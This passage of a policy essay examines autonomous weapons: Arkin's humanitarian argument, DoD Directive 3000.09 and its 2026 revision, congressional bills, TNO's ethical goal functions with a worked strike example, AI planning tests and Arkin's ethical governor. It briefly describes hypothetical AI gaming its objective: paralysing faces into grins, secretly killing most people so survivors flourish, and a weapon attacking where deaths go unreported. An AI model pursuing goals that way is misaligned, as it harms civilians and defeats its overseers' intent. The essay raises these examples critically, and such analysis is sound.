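A person operating a robot by remote control would also be safe at Arkin's checkpoint, and could wait just as long as an autonomous robot for the car to stop. So his argument about fear supports taking soldiers out of danger, but not necessarily letting machines decide whether to fire. To justify autonomy, its defenders need to identify situations in which a remote operator would be too slow or out of reach.

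Missile defence is the clearest case of an operator being too slow. A crew may have seconds to respond to one missile, and if 30 arrive together, nobody can approve 30 shots one by one. But the ICRC would also allow such defences, so this example doesn't help much in deciding whether to allow weapons that search for and attack people or vehicles.

Jamming matters more for attacks. A remotely piloted drone needs a radio link, and an enemy who cuts the link can make it useless. The Congressional Research Service says the expected military benefit of autonomous weapons is that they could operate where communications are poor or absent. An operator can partly get around jamming by choosing a target before the link fails and letting the drone finish the attack, as the Ukrainians did in Operation Spiderweb. This works for bombers parked on an airfield but much less well for tanks that have moved.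 Jamming also weakens one of the usual safeguards, because an operator who cannot reach the drone to give it a target also cannot call it off.

Autonomy can also save an army's own troops, because it lets a small force do work that would otherwise put many people near the front. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) puts protecting American troops first among the benefits of military AI, followed by precise operations that do less harm to civilians. A US government white paper from March 2018, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, had already made the second point, arguing that automated targeting can let weapons strike "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage".

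American officials have also said that the United States may be compelled to build autonomous weapons if its competitors do. This is a reason for the United States not to give up such weapons on its own, but it is a weak reason to reject a treaty that would also bind its competitors, unless one expects them to cheat.

### What the law already requires

Proponents argue that no new treaty is needed because the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution already bind the people who order an attack. A commander who sends a swarm of autonomous weapons into a crowded market has broken the law, just like one who shells it.

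In *"Out of the Loop"* (2013), Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two American specialists in military law, distinguish weapons that are unlawful in themselves from lawful weapons used unlawfully. A rifle is lawful, although a soldier can murder someone with it. They argue that even an autonomous weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers, and would be a crime to use in a city, would not be unlawful in itself, because a commander could use it where there are no civilians, for example against tanks in a remote desert or warships far from shipping lanes.

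Article 36 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires its parties to determine, before they use a new weapon, whether it would break international law. The United States never ratified the protocol, but its own rules require a legal review.

The ICRC agrees with supporters of existing law that it binds whoever activates an autonomous weapon, but argues that general duties are not enough without specific limits on targets, places and duration. Supporters reply that specific limits go out of date and may forbid harmless uses. Their case is weak on enforcement, because each state reviews its own weapons and rarely publishes the result. Outsiders have to trust that a review took place and that reviewers would have rejected a bad weapon.

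### The good machine and the real one

Critics often object that Arkin compares real soldiers with an imaginary robot. The robot that waits calmly at the checkpoint doesn't exist, but companies already sell drones that can attack on their own, perhaps badly. A 2021 United Nations report described the possible use in Libya of the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, against supply convoys and retreating fighters. According to Just Security, its use without a data link to an operator led some analysts to call it fully autonomous, a description the manufacturer disputes.

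Defenders reasonably reply that they don't want every autonomous weapon allowed. If a drone can't distinguish a fighter from a farmer, sending it into a village is already illegal, and a treaty would add only a second prohibition. Some machines, such as the naval guns that shoot down missiles, have met this legal standard within narrow limits. Supporters of a ban are hopeful too, because they compare today's unreliable weapons with a treaty that every major power obeys.

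Arkin accepts part of the criticism. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he supported Heyns's call for a moratorium but opposed a permanent ban because the technology might save civilians. These positions seem consistent. If the case for the weapons is that good ones would kill fewer innocent people, an army should have to show that a weapon would do so before using it.

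The answer therefore depends on whether armies actually test these machines and reject the ones that fail. The American procedure is the obvious one to examine.

### Directive 3000.09, step by step

The U.S. Department of Defense set American policy in *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The directive does not ban any kind of autonomous weapon, but it requires testing for all of them and approval from very senior officials for some.

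Suppose the US Army wants the swarm that the brigade at the river sent after the tanks, in a version that can hunt them individually once they scatter. The first step is to find out whether it needs a senior review. Four groups of weapons do not:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at equipment;
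- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, as a jammer might.

A ship's automatic gun belongs to the second group. The swarm belongs to none of the groups, even if an operator watches it, because it chooses its own targets and is used to attack. An autonomous weapon that targets people would also need the review, even if it only defended a base, because both exemptions for defence apply only to weapons that target equipment.

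The swarm would then need two sets of approvals:

| Stage | Who must approve | What they verify |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design allows human judgement, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and takes account of risks to non-targets; there are plans for testing; lawyers have completed a preliminary review |
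| Before fielding | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman | Tests under realistic conditions cover reliability and enemy countermeasures; engineers can reprogram the system quickly; operators have training and a clear way to switch it off; lawyers have completed a full review |

If the swarm cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area, it must stop or prompt an operator for further input. Once the swarm is deployed, the military service that owns it must watch for changes that require more testing. A new version needs another senior review if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings differ too much for the earlier approval to cover it.

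The directive's definition of failure is close to Simpson and Müller's test. Minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It does not mean the lowest possible risk, which an army could achieve by never attacking. The directive gives no figure for what is acceptable, so in practice the reviewing officials decide.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the reviewing officials can also ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The directive does not define the phrase or limit how long a waiver lasts. Even with a waiver, the separate requirements for testing, legal review and compliance with the law of war still apply. Since the defence act for the 2026 fiscal year, the department has had to tell Congress about any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service.

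### Judgement without a human in the loop

The directive's standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", doesn't require a person to approve each target, though many people read it that way. The brigade's commander could decide that the vehicles in a valley are enemy tanks and that no civilians are there, then authorize the swarm to attack in that valley for 30 minutes. If that decision was careful and lawful, it could count as appropriate judgment even though nobody would choose the individual tanks.

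The phrase is deliberately vague. In another white paper, from August 2018, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term and said that no single level of judgement suits every context. For example, a sailor may only need to decide when to switch on a gun that defends a ship, while a strike near a hospital may need someone to study the target until impact.

Even the Pentagon has described its policy inaccurately. In *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a report by the Washington news outlet NOTUS, a defence official said the department "maintains in Directive 3000.09" that a human has always been in the loop. The directive contains no such rule, and its review process would have little purpose if it did. The official may have been describing current practice. The official also summarised the legal argument for allowing autonomous weapons by saying that the operator and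 the chain of command are responsible for using AI lawfully.

The public has little information about how well the process works. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 finding by congressional researchers that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. When campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any had done so since the policy began, an official declined to discuss individual weapons. The services may have avoided building anything that needed review, or reviews may have happened in secret. Congress now receives an annual report on the approval and deployment of these weapons.

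The directive requires AI in weapons to follow the department's ethical principles for AI, which say it must be traceable, reliable and possible to switch off. An October 2026 report by Congress's watchdog covered Pentagon projects that included target-recognition weapons. Eisner (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that officials admitted projects do not always closely follow the department's related AI guidelines. This doesn't show that any unsafe weapon reached the field, but it weakens the assurance that internal rules are enough, which the case for existing law relies on.

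### The revision

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the memorandum ordering the 90-day update. It also requires an annual review of the directive. The memorandum instructs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to make sure AI systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

The deadline for the revised directive was 3 September, but no new version appears to have become public by early December, so nobody outside the government can say whether the Pentagon finished it or what it changed. A 2023 law requires the department to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, so members of Congress may know more than they have said. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version remains the best public guide to American policy.

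Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona and a former marine, objected to the timetable within a week. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker reviews could lead to attacks on American troops, allies or local civilians. The United States depends on other countries for bases and permission to fly over their territory, and he also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into an accident so that the host government would withdraw that permission. Even someone indifferent to the ethics should accept this argument for careful testing.

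Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who ran the polling experiments, worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official. He told NOTUS that he was less concerned about the update because he trusts the military to want weapons that work. He has a point, since no commander wants a drone that might attack its own side. But commanders have less incentive to insist on reliability when the likely victims are foreign civilians. Horowitz also thinks Congress should write the human role in decisions about force into law.

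### Congress tries to write the policy into law

The Pentagon can rewrite a directive at any time because it is an internal order. In June 2026, several members of Congress, most of them Democrats, proposed laws that would be harder to change. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, attributes the sudden interest to unease about the administration's changes to AI policy. In January, Hegseth had ordered that companies supplying AI must accept "any lawful use" of it, which led to a dispute with the AI company Anthropic over fully autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

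The most influential proposal is the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), from Chris Coons and Jack Reed, two senior Democrats in the U.S. Senate. It would allow autonomous weapons and make it policy to "maximize uses of autonomy" as far as practicable, under continuous and rigorous human oversight. It would turn much of the directive's review into law, but give one under secretary the main responsibility for it instead of requiring three officials to agree. Each verification would expire after three years. The bill would also forbid using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, and forbid autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgement.

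The bill does little to explain that last phrase. It sets out two "levels of human judgment", but defines them by how dangerous the weapon would be if it failed, and doesn't specify what a person must do at either level. The exceptions contain a clearer rule. The secretary of defense could exempt a weapon from continuous human monitoring after finding it safer and more reliable for its purpose than verified alternatives under continuous human supervision. The defence committees would then have 30 days to object. This rule would put Arkin's argument into law and place the burden of proof on those who want the weapon.

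On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee put much of the Coons–Reed text into its draft of the annual defence bill. According to Liang, the committee's version would require a way for a person to intervene, records of how a system selected its targets, and a register of failures and near misses. It would also rely on the Pentagon's testing office to check that the weapons work in realistic conditions. The administration proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds. The House committee's version leaves far more to the Pentagon, and Liang considered it uncertain whether the Senate rules would pass the full Congress.

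Other senators had narrower aims. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would ban AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons, which the committee's draft would not do. Adam Schiff introduced *S. 4697* (2026), on design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. None of these proposals adopts the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people. Congress has mostly debated how to supervise autonomous weapons, with little support for giving them up.

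### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under an officer of four-star rank, the highest in the peacetime American military. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the command is meant to deal with a purchasing system that can't keep pace with technology. In June, the Senate committee's draft had already recommended a command for robotics and autonomous systems.

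The Autonomous Warfare Command doesn't exist yet. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on a 30 November order from the team setting it up. The team wants to settle its requests for new powers with Congress by the end of December, send the president a candidate for commander by 7 January 2027, and have the command working at a basic level by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind. According to the memo, if no law passes in time, the defense secretary can delegate the powers he already has.

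The command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems. Despite the command's name, many of these will have pilots on the ground rather than operate autonomously. Creating the command would not change who approves a weapon under the 2023 directive. The directive also forbids commanders to use or modify a weapon in ways that require a senior review unless the weapon has had that review.

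The two could still conflict. The command is meant to adapt quickly, but a substantial change to an autonomous weapon's algorithms or targets can require two more reviews by three of the Pentagon's busiest officials. If the new command manages to change its drones every few months, the Pentagon will be under pressure to speed up the reviews, grant more waivers or narrow the list of changes that require one.

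## The case for choosing among courses of action by values set in advance

An official who approves a weapon under Directive 3000.09 decides whether it is reliable enough to use. Nobody in that process has to say how many civilian deaths the army would accept to stop a column of tanks. Commanders make that judgement later for each attack, often in a hurry. In the Dutch military journal *Militaire Spectator*, Elands, Huizing and three colleagues propose making as much of that judgement as possible in advance. All five are researchers at TNO, a Dutch institute that works on AI for the defence ministry. People would express a society's values and a mission's aims as a mathematical formula, and a machine would choose the plan that scores best.

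The TNO researchers agree with campaigners that humans should decide who lives and who dies, and that no machine should set its own goals. They avoid the word "autonomous" because they think it suggests otherwise, and write about "intelligent systems" instead. They disagree with campaigners mostly about timing. Asaro wants a person to judge every use of lethal force when it happens. The researchers would have people do most of the moral reasoning before the mission begins, when they have time to think, and then let a commander approve or reject the machine's plan.

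### Faults in present practice

The argument for the scheme starts with three complaints about how armies make decisions now.

One argument for setting values in advance is that people otherwise make ethical judgements too quickly and at the wrong level. Rules of engagement come from the top, and someone further down has to interpret them. Suppose a brigade's rules forbid "unnecessary" damage near medical buildings, and its drones find enemy tanks 200 metres from a clinic. A captain may have two minutes to decide what "unnecessary" means. People reason badly under such pressure, and soldiers may feel uncertain or uncomfortable about making the choice. Elands and colleagues believe the legislature should make such choices.

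This is only partly convincing. A legislature can decide beforehand how heavily civilian lives should count, but a person or machine at the scene still has to find out how many patients are in the clinic.

Another complaint is that armies rarely work out how their actions lead to their goals. A commander usually makes that connection in words rather than numbers, so the staff measures effort, such as flights flown or bombs dropped. The brigade might report 40 drone attacks on a supply road without knowing whether fewer shells reached the enemy's guns. To choose between plans, a machine needs numbers that link each action to its effects and those effects to the goal.

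The last complaint is that too many people and programs contribute to each attack for anyone to understand the whole. Software already helps estimate collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property near a target. Its designers decided which information mattered, what to ignore as noise and how to handle uncertainty, and a commander who reads the estimate may know nothing about those decisions. Analysts, pilots and lawyers make further decisions. It becomes hard to say who is responsible for the result, which political theorists call the problem of many hands.

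Elands and colleagues conclude that meaningful human control is already difficult to achieve, so a critic should compare their scheme with what armies actually do, much as Arkin compares robots with real soldiers. Their conclusion doesn't show that a formula would do better, and they offer no data on how often the three faults lead to bad attacks.

### From parliament to the machine

Rules of engagement programmed directly into the machine would be easy to read, and it would usually be clear when one had been broken. But the TNO researchers argue that nobody can write a rule for every situation, and that when two rules conflict, someone has to weigh them anyway. Werkhoven, Kester and Neerincx (2018) make a similar point about procedures in *Telling autonomous systems what to do*, where they argue that there are far too many combinations of situations and actions to cover. They want people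 to tell a machine how good or bad each possible outcome would be, and leave it to work out what to do.

A goal function is a formula for choosing among courses of action by values set in advance. Elands and colleagues explain it with a self-driving car taking a passenger across town. The passenger wants to arrive soon and in comfort, while everyone else wants safe roads and clean air. The goal function gives each aim a weight and adds up the weighted scores for each combination of route and driving style. The car picks the combination with the best total, and its choice may differ from day to day with the traffic.

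In a military mission, the weights come from several sources. For the brigade at the river, the process would run roughly like this:

1. The legislature writes the ethical goal function, which states the society's legal and ethical values, including the laws of war. It should apply to any kind of operation. It might, for example, set how many points a plan loses for each civilian death.
2. The government and the military authorities approve the mission, set its strategic goals and issue rules of engagement. They might tell the brigade to hold the crossing and not to fire across a nearby border.
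3. The commander writes the mission goal function, which gives weights to aims such as stopping the tanks, keeping the bridge intact and saving ammunition. It has to comply with the ethical goal function, the law and the rules of engagement.
4. The system estimates the current situation from its sensors and predicts what each course of action would lead to. A shot may miss, so it considers several possible outcomes for each plan and combines their scores into a single number.
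5. The system selects the plan with the best number and explains it to the commander, who approves or vetoes it.
6. During the attack, the system reports how well it is achieving the mission's goals. The commander or an operator can abort if it performs badly or departs from the mission goal function.

The manufacturer has to test the system beforehand against the ethical goal function and various possible missions. The commander can also ask it what it would do in hypothetical situations. The system may never change its own goal function. After the mission, courts can use the functions and the system's explanations to determine who was responsible for anything unlawful. A person who overrode the system's plan may also have to justify doing so.

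If a mission begins before the legislature has written anything, the commander may define the ethical part himself under time pressure, and the legislature can evaluate his choices. This exception is practical, but it brings back the hurried ethical judgement that the scheme is supposed to remove. If legislatures are slow, the exception could become the normal procedure.

The plan the commander approves might also leave some targets unspecified. The ICRC would still count drones with an approved plan to hunt scattered tanks as autonomous weapons. So the scheme offers a way to control such weapons, but someone who thinks a human must choose each target would still reject it.

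### A worked example

Suppose the brigade's system finds a vehicle in a village that seems to be preparing to fire rockets. The commander has given 10 points for stopping such a threat. The legislature takes away *w* points for each civilian death. The system has three plans:

- strike now, with a 90% chance of stopping the threat and a 1 in 6 chance of killing three civilians;
- wait for a clearer shot, with a 60% chance of stopping it and a 1 in 20 chance of killing one civilian;
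- break off, which earns nothing and loses nothing.

One way to combine the possible outcomes is to average them, weighting each by its probability. Economists call this the expected value. Striking earns 0.9 × 10 = 9 points and causes 3 × 1/6 = 0.5 deaths on average, so it scores 9 − 0.5*w*. Waiting earns 6 points and causes 0.05 deaths, so it scores 6 − 0.05*w*.

| Plan | Expected score | At *w* = 4 | At *w* = 10 | Worst possible score |
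|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike now | 9 − 0.5*w* | 7.0 | 4.0 | −3*w* |
| Wait | 6 − 0.05*w* | 5.8 | 5.5 | −*w* |
| Break off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The system will propose to strike if each death subtracts 4 points, and to wait if each death subtracts 10. The proposal changes at *w* = 6.67, where the two scores are equal (9 − 0.5*w* = 6 − 0.05*w*). A legislature that set *w* above 6.67 would therefore have decided that the brigade should wait, without knowing about this village.

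However, the commander's values also affect the result. Suppose the legislature sets *w* at 10 and the commander thinks this mission is vital, so he gives 20 points for stopping the threat. Striking then scores 13.0 and waiting 11.5, so the system strikes after all. The decision depends only on the ratio between the two numbers, so the commander can undo the legislature's choice by raising his own. Elands and colleagues require the mission goal function to comply with the ethical one, but they give no formula for checking this. The simplest check would be a cap on how much a commander may value military aims relative to civilian lives.

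The system's predictions matter as much as the weights. At *w* = 4, the system chooses to strike as long as it puts the chance of killing three people below about 27%. If an engineer's software estimates that chance at 17% when it is actually 30%, the system will choose to strike, even though the same weights would have ruled out the strike with the correct estimate.

The TNO researchers also mention a more cautious way to combine outcomes, which is to compare each plan's worst possible outcome and choose the least bad. A strike could miss the vehicle and kill three people, and waiting could end with the threat still there and one person dead. Breaking off can't do worse than 0, so this method chooses it at any *w* above zero, however small the risk of the other plans.

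Breaking off scores 0 only because the formula leaves out the harm the rockets would do later. Suppose they would kill two civilians at the crossing if nobody stopped the vehicle, and each of those deaths also subtracted *w* points. At *w* = 10, striking now would score 2.0 on average, waiting −2.5 and breaking off −20. The system would strike at any value of *w*, because striking now leads to the fewest expected deaths overall, so an omission from the formula can matter more than the choice of weights. The worst-case method would still break off, since any plan can fail, and a failed strike could leave five civilians dead, while breaking off would leave two.

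### Scoring the route as well as the result

The example assigns points to results, such as a destroyed vehicle or three dead civilians. Elands and colleagues want the goal function to value each transition, the whole step from one situation to another. A simpler goal function, which values only the resulting situation s', is written U(s'). A function that values transitions is written U(s, a, s'), where s is the situation beforehand and a is the action that leads from s to s'.

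The difference matters because armies can reach the same result in very different ways. Two missions could both end with the brigade holding the crossing and ten enemy soldiers dead. In one, the soldiers died fighting. In the other, the system killed them after they had surrendered. If s' records only who holds the crossing and how many people are dead, U(s') gives both missions the same score. U(s, a, s') can give the killing of prisoners a very low score, because s records the surrender and a records that the system fired.

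With transitions, a legislature could also treat the deaths its army causes differently from the deaths it fails to prevent. In the rocket example, it might still subtract 10 points for each civilian the brigade kills, but only 2 for each civilian the rockets kill. Striking now would then score 3.6, waiting 3.9 and breaking off −4, so the system would wait. It would strike if the legislature subtracted more than 2.5 points for each civilian the rockets kill. Many people think killing someone is worse than failing to save someone, but they would probably disagree about whether it is four times worse.

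The theory behind this is augmented utilitarianism, which Leon Kester, one of the five TNO researchers, developed with Nadisha-Marie Aliman of Utrecht University. In *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, Aliman and Kester (2019) start from classical utilitarianism, which judges an action by how much happiness results from it. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most things people can.) They worry about what a machine would do if it took such a goal literally. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine ordered to make people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins. This kind of failure is called perverse instantiation.

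A better definition of the goal would help, but Aliman and Kester argue that it would not be enough. A machine whose goal was that everyone should flourish could secretly kill most of the population, so that the few people left in later generations all flourished. That plan might score well under U(s'), which scores only the final result and leaves out people's objection to how the machine reached it. Similarly, a weapon that lost points only for reported civilian deaths might choose to attack in places where nobody would report them.

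In *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, Aliman and Kester (2019) argue that the function should take account of who acts, what they do, whom it affects and who is judging. By contrast, they say, virtue ethics concentrates on the character of the person acting, duty-based ethics on the action, and utilitarianism on its consequences. They draw support from psychology, including a theory that people condemn an act more strongly the more they see it as a deliberate agent harming a vulnerable victim. Observers differ in what they see, so the full formula is Uₓ(s, a, s'), where x is the person judging. Opinions also change, so society would have to revise its function regularly, much as it holds regular elections. Measuring what millions of observers value, and combining the results into one function, is another large problem.

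*Moral programming* (Aliman and Kester, 2022) describes augmented utilitarianism as an empty scaffold that people can fill with values from almost any ethical theory, so despite its name it doesn't tell anyone to maximise happiness. This makes it useful in a country whose citizens disagree about ethics, but it gives little protection against bad values. A society that cared little about foreign civilians could set a low *w* for them, and its function would accurately model what it believed. The TNO scheme would rely on the laws of war and outside critics of the published function to prevent this.

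The mathematical change is also smaller than it looks. A programmer could often get the same effect from U(s') by including more history in the description of the result, such as "ten prisoners killed" instead of "ten soldiers killed". The important step is deciding to record such facts. Recording more of them makes the function harder to write, because the number of possible transitions is enormous. Aliman and Kester accept that people can only approximate the function.

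### Keeping the goal apart from the method

In many older systems, no line of code states the objective. A missile might steer towards the hottest object in view because its programmers wrote the steering software that way. An army that wants it to do something else has to rewrite the software, and in effect the manufacturer has chosen the goal.

Elands and colleagues want to separate the goal function, which specifies what people want, from the problem-solving software, which works out how to achieve it. In the rocket example, if the legislature raised *w* from 4 to 10, the planning program would switch from striking to waiting, and nobody would need to retrain or rebuild it.

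Aliman, Kester and colleagues named this separation in *Orthogonality-based disentanglement of responsibilities for ethical intelligent systems*. "Orthogonal" here means that goals and problem-solving ability can vary independently, so people can combine any goal function with the same planner. In *Moral programming*, Aliman and Kester distinguish this from Bostrom's better-known thesis that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Their claim is more modest, because the scheme needs only one workable design in which the separation holds. Their candidates include deep-learning systems and planners that use Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of a series of choices with uncertain results.

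The separation is supposed to make responsibility clearer. The legislature is responsible for the ethical values, the commander for the military aims, and the engineers for whether the system predicts well and follows its goal function. If a strike kills three people because *w* was only 4, voters can complain to their representatives. If it kills them because the software estimated the risk at 1 in 6 when it was 1 in 2, the engineers or whoever approved their tests are at fault.

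In practice, value judgments may also enter the part of the system that makes predictions, which is supposed to contain none. To predict civilian deaths, the software has to classify people, and somebody has to decide how it should classify, say, a civilian lorry driver carrying shells to the front. The law can guide that decision, but much of the detail would end up in a prediction model that few legislators will read. Responsibility for some of the value judgments would therefore again be spread across many people.

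Large language models seem to fit the scheme less well than conventional planners. A language model picks up priorities from its training, and adding a list of weights to its instructions doesn't guarantee that the model will follow them. A designer could instead have the model suggest plans and a separate program score them using the legislature's weights, but the program could choose only among the plans the model suggested.

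### Claimed advantages and missing evidence

The scheme's most attractive feature is that people could inspect it. A commander weighs lives against military advantage largely in his head. If a country published its ethical goal function, campaigners, allies and courts could see how much weight it gave a civilian death and argue that the weight should be higher. Elands and colleagues also expect publication to correct the idea that "killer robots" pursue goals of their own.

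Publication would also help the enemy. At *w* = 10, a strike with a 90% chance of success scores worse than breaking off once it would kill more than 0.9 civilians on average. An enemy who knew this could work out roughly how many people to keep near a rocket launcher. Armies already face opponents who hide among civilians, but they don't normally tell those opponents exactly how many expected civilian deaths would rule out a strike. Aliman and Kester recognise that someone who understands a society's ethics can search for situations in which the function gives an answer most people would find appalling, and they suggest treating the design of these functions partly as a security problem. The TNO researchers suggest that blockchain might prevent malicious tampering with a function, but it wouldn't stop anyone from exploiting a published one.

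They also claim that the scheme would relieve commanders of much of the burden of moral decisions. They argue that too much moral pressure can make commanders over-cautious and less effective, and that haste leads to biased thinking. Better preparation would probably reduce some errors. But Heyns would object that whoever decides to kill ought to feel that burden, and his case for prohibition depends partly on that claim. Whether readers see this relief as an advantage will probably depend on whether they accept his argument.

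Proponents also claim that armies would fight more effectively because every action would have to contribute to a stated goal. This is plausible if the formula captures the real goal. If it doesn't, the system will efficiently pursue the wrong goal, and a commander who watches only the score may be slow to notice.

The researchers write that their claims "remain to be validated through scientific research". They propose to begin with experiments that estimate people's values from their choices between options. Later work would test whether teams of people and machines behave as the ethical goal function requires, particularly when the machines keep learning. Engineers would also have to build systems and test whether they remain reliable in larger and messier problems.

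Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) developed an ethical goal function for automated vehicles in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*. No comparable function for a weapon appears to be public. Without one, nobody can test whether the scheme would kill fewer civilians than ordinary command.

In their 2022 chapter, Aliman and Kester add two limits. The first is that a moral model usually assumes its designers know all the options and outcomes beforehand, whereas people facing a hard choice often invent a new option. For example, a captain might telephone someone in the village and ask the residents to leave. Aliman and Kester thought AI could not be creative in this way. Planning software can now produce options faster than any staff, so that part of their objection may have weakened, but a goal function still can't score a consideration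 that nobody included in it.

The other limit is speed, because an explanation is useful only if the commander understands it before the damage is done. Aliman and Kester cite the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who in 1960 imagined an automatic bottle factory whose owner is bankrupt and surrounded by unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. A battle leaves much less time than that, so the commander's approval may be the weakest step in the scheme.

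### How close current planning software comes

Armies have started using programs that carry out parts of this process. The closest published design comes from three South Korean researchers, two of whom work for the country's defence ministry and its defence research agency. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, describe a system that would plan an operation in four stages:

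- a language model reads the orders from headquarters and extracts the tasks, aims and constraints;
- AI combines these with data on the terrain, the enemy and the available forces to generate several courses of action;
- a simulated battle tests each one against what the enemy seems most likely to do;
- the system compares them by probability of success, expected damage and reliability, then recommends one and explains it to the commander.

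Like the TNO researchers, Park and colleagues insist on explanations. They want the system to show how it reached each prediction and at which phase of the battle a plan gains or loses its advantage. But their design has no ethical goal function. Although it maps hospitals and cultural sites as non-military factors that may influence the operation, none of its criteria for comparing plans is specifically about civilians.

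A program that ranked the three plans in the rocket example by probability of success alone would always recommend striking, because 90% is more than 60%. In effect, it would have set *w* at zero. A commander could still reject the plan, but he would have to weigh the omitted value himself.

Park and colleagues propose a design and do not report tests of a complete system. The US Air Force has tested simpler tools in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In one 2025 experiment, planners had to work out how to strike a set of targets with particular aircraft and weapons. Human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Some of the AI plans would not have worked. Major General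 Robert Claude described the mistakes as subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. Subtle mistakes are harder for a commander to catch before approving a plan.

By the U.S. Air Force's own account, the tools were about as accurate as the human planners, although the developers had only two weeks to write the software. In one case, one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

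A third experiment that September produced better results. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that the best tools generated plans in under a minute and that 97% of them were viable. Human planners took around 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans were viable. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the humans because it sets them against the best of several tools. It also used a kind of scenario that Air Force training doesn't usually cover, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had to add the effects of weather by hand, so the experiment did not fully test the kind of mistake Claude had described. Even so, it suggests that software can already generate and compare plans well enough for that part of the TNO scheme to be realistic.

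The experiments provide much less evidence about values. The tools considered risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and the routes, but Henley mentions no weights for civilian harm. A plan counted as "viable" if it made tactical sense, so a viable plan could still be unlawful.

Software in daily use helps people choose among military plans, but here too no legislature has written a formula for it to apply. The American military uses the Maven Smart System to find and manage targets. A user can select a target that AI has detected, see which weapons are nearby and compare the options by measures such as time to strike, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. NATO announced in August 2026 that its own version was fully operational, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026).

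Language models make the gap harder to see. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) explains that COA-GPT, the program that soldiers tried out in California, works from a commander's mission, given in words or pictures, and from military doctrine included in its instructions. Such a program may well take civilians into account, because doctrine and its training data discuss them, but it can work without a stated *w* that anyone could check. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) found few benchmarks that systematically test how language models behave in military decisions. A commander who relies on a language model may therefore not know how much weight it gives a civilian death, or whether it would give the same death the same weight tomorrow.

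## Fixed rules as an alternative to weighted values

A goal function can rank a plan highly despite almost any harm if the plan scores enough points elsewhere, which is how the commander in the rocket example could override the legislature. Many people would prefer to give a weapon a list of things it must never do. Each rule on the list, called a hard limit or red line, excludes a course of action however well it scores. Engineers have built rule-based controls for armed robots but have tested them mostly in simulation.

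### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, who made the humanitarian case for autonomous weapons, also designed the best-known system of this type. He and two colleagues demonstrated it in 2009 with funding from the US Army. They called it an ethical governor, after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. The robot's ordinary software proposes an attack, and the governor decides whether the command reaches the weapon:

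1. It turns sensor data and mission information into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital".
2. It checks the prohibitions. Those from the laws of war stay in permanent memory, and changing them requires a special two-key permission. Those from the rules of engagement can change with each mission. If the attack would break any active prohibition, the governor blocks it.
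3. It checks the obligations. At least one active order must require the attack, for example an order to engage enemy convoys. Otherwise the governor blocks it.
4. It estimates collateral damage. Starting with the most effective weapon, it searches for a release point that would destroy the target, break no prohibition and do the least harm. A table sets how much harm is acceptable for targets of each priority, from 1 to 5. If the harm is too great, the governor tries a less effective weapon.
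5. If it finds an acceptable combination, the robot may fire. If not, the governor blocks the attack and reports the reason.

Arkin's team published two scenarios with a simulated drone. In one, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside a zone where it could attack, but the governor classified the cemetery as a cultural landmark and blocked the strike. In the other, an enemy convoy had stopped near a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point from which a bomb would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The convoy's priority was only 2, for which the table allowed low collateral damage, so the governor approved the attack.

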